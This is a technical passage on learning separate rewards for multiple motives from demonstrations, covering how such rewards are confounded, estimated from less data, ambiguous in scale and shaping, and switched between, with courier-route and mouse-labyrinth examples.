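Motives that lead to the same behaviour in training can't be separated, however different they are. Before the canal path opened, the couriers who lost 1.2 and 4 points per crowded block took the same route. EM has no basis for putting them in different groups, so it will probably assign them one reward, which is wrong for at least one of them after the path opens.

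Each reward is also learned from less data. If 100 demonstrations come equally from five motives, each reward has only 20, and its sampling error is about 2.2 times as large as if all 100 shared a motive. Bighashdel and colleagues reduce this error by using one neural network to compute features for all the rewards and learning only a linear function of those features for each motive. But a spurious feature in the shared network can then affect every reward. Even with entirely separate rewards, the learner can penalise cobbles instead of crowds in each group's reward if crowded blocks always have cobbles.

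Each learned reward has its own shaping ambiguity. With a single environment, each reward has one free number per state, so three motives give three free numbers per state. Knowing which motive was active does not remove them.

Separately learned rewards may differ in scale, which matters when they are combined. Suppose cautious couriers take the quiet street 90% of the time, while hurried couriers are easily distracted and take it 40% of the time. Under the exponential rule, the quiet street's reward is 2.20 higher than the alternative's for the first group and 0.41 lower for the second. A planner that adds the two rewards gives the cautious motive more than five times the weight of the hurried one. This difference reflects how consistently people act, which may be unrelated to how much the outcome matters to them.

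Someone also has to decide which motive applies in a new setting. If the designer knows who the agent is working for, a few observations may be enough to decide. If the motive changes within an episode, the learner needs a rule for when to switch, and that rule can also come to depend on facts about the training environment. In the labyrinth experiment, PRISM's switching network receives the mouse's location and action, so it can learn that mice tend to change aims at particular places. If someone moved the water port and corrected all three rewards, the network could still switch to the homing reward when the agent reached the old port.
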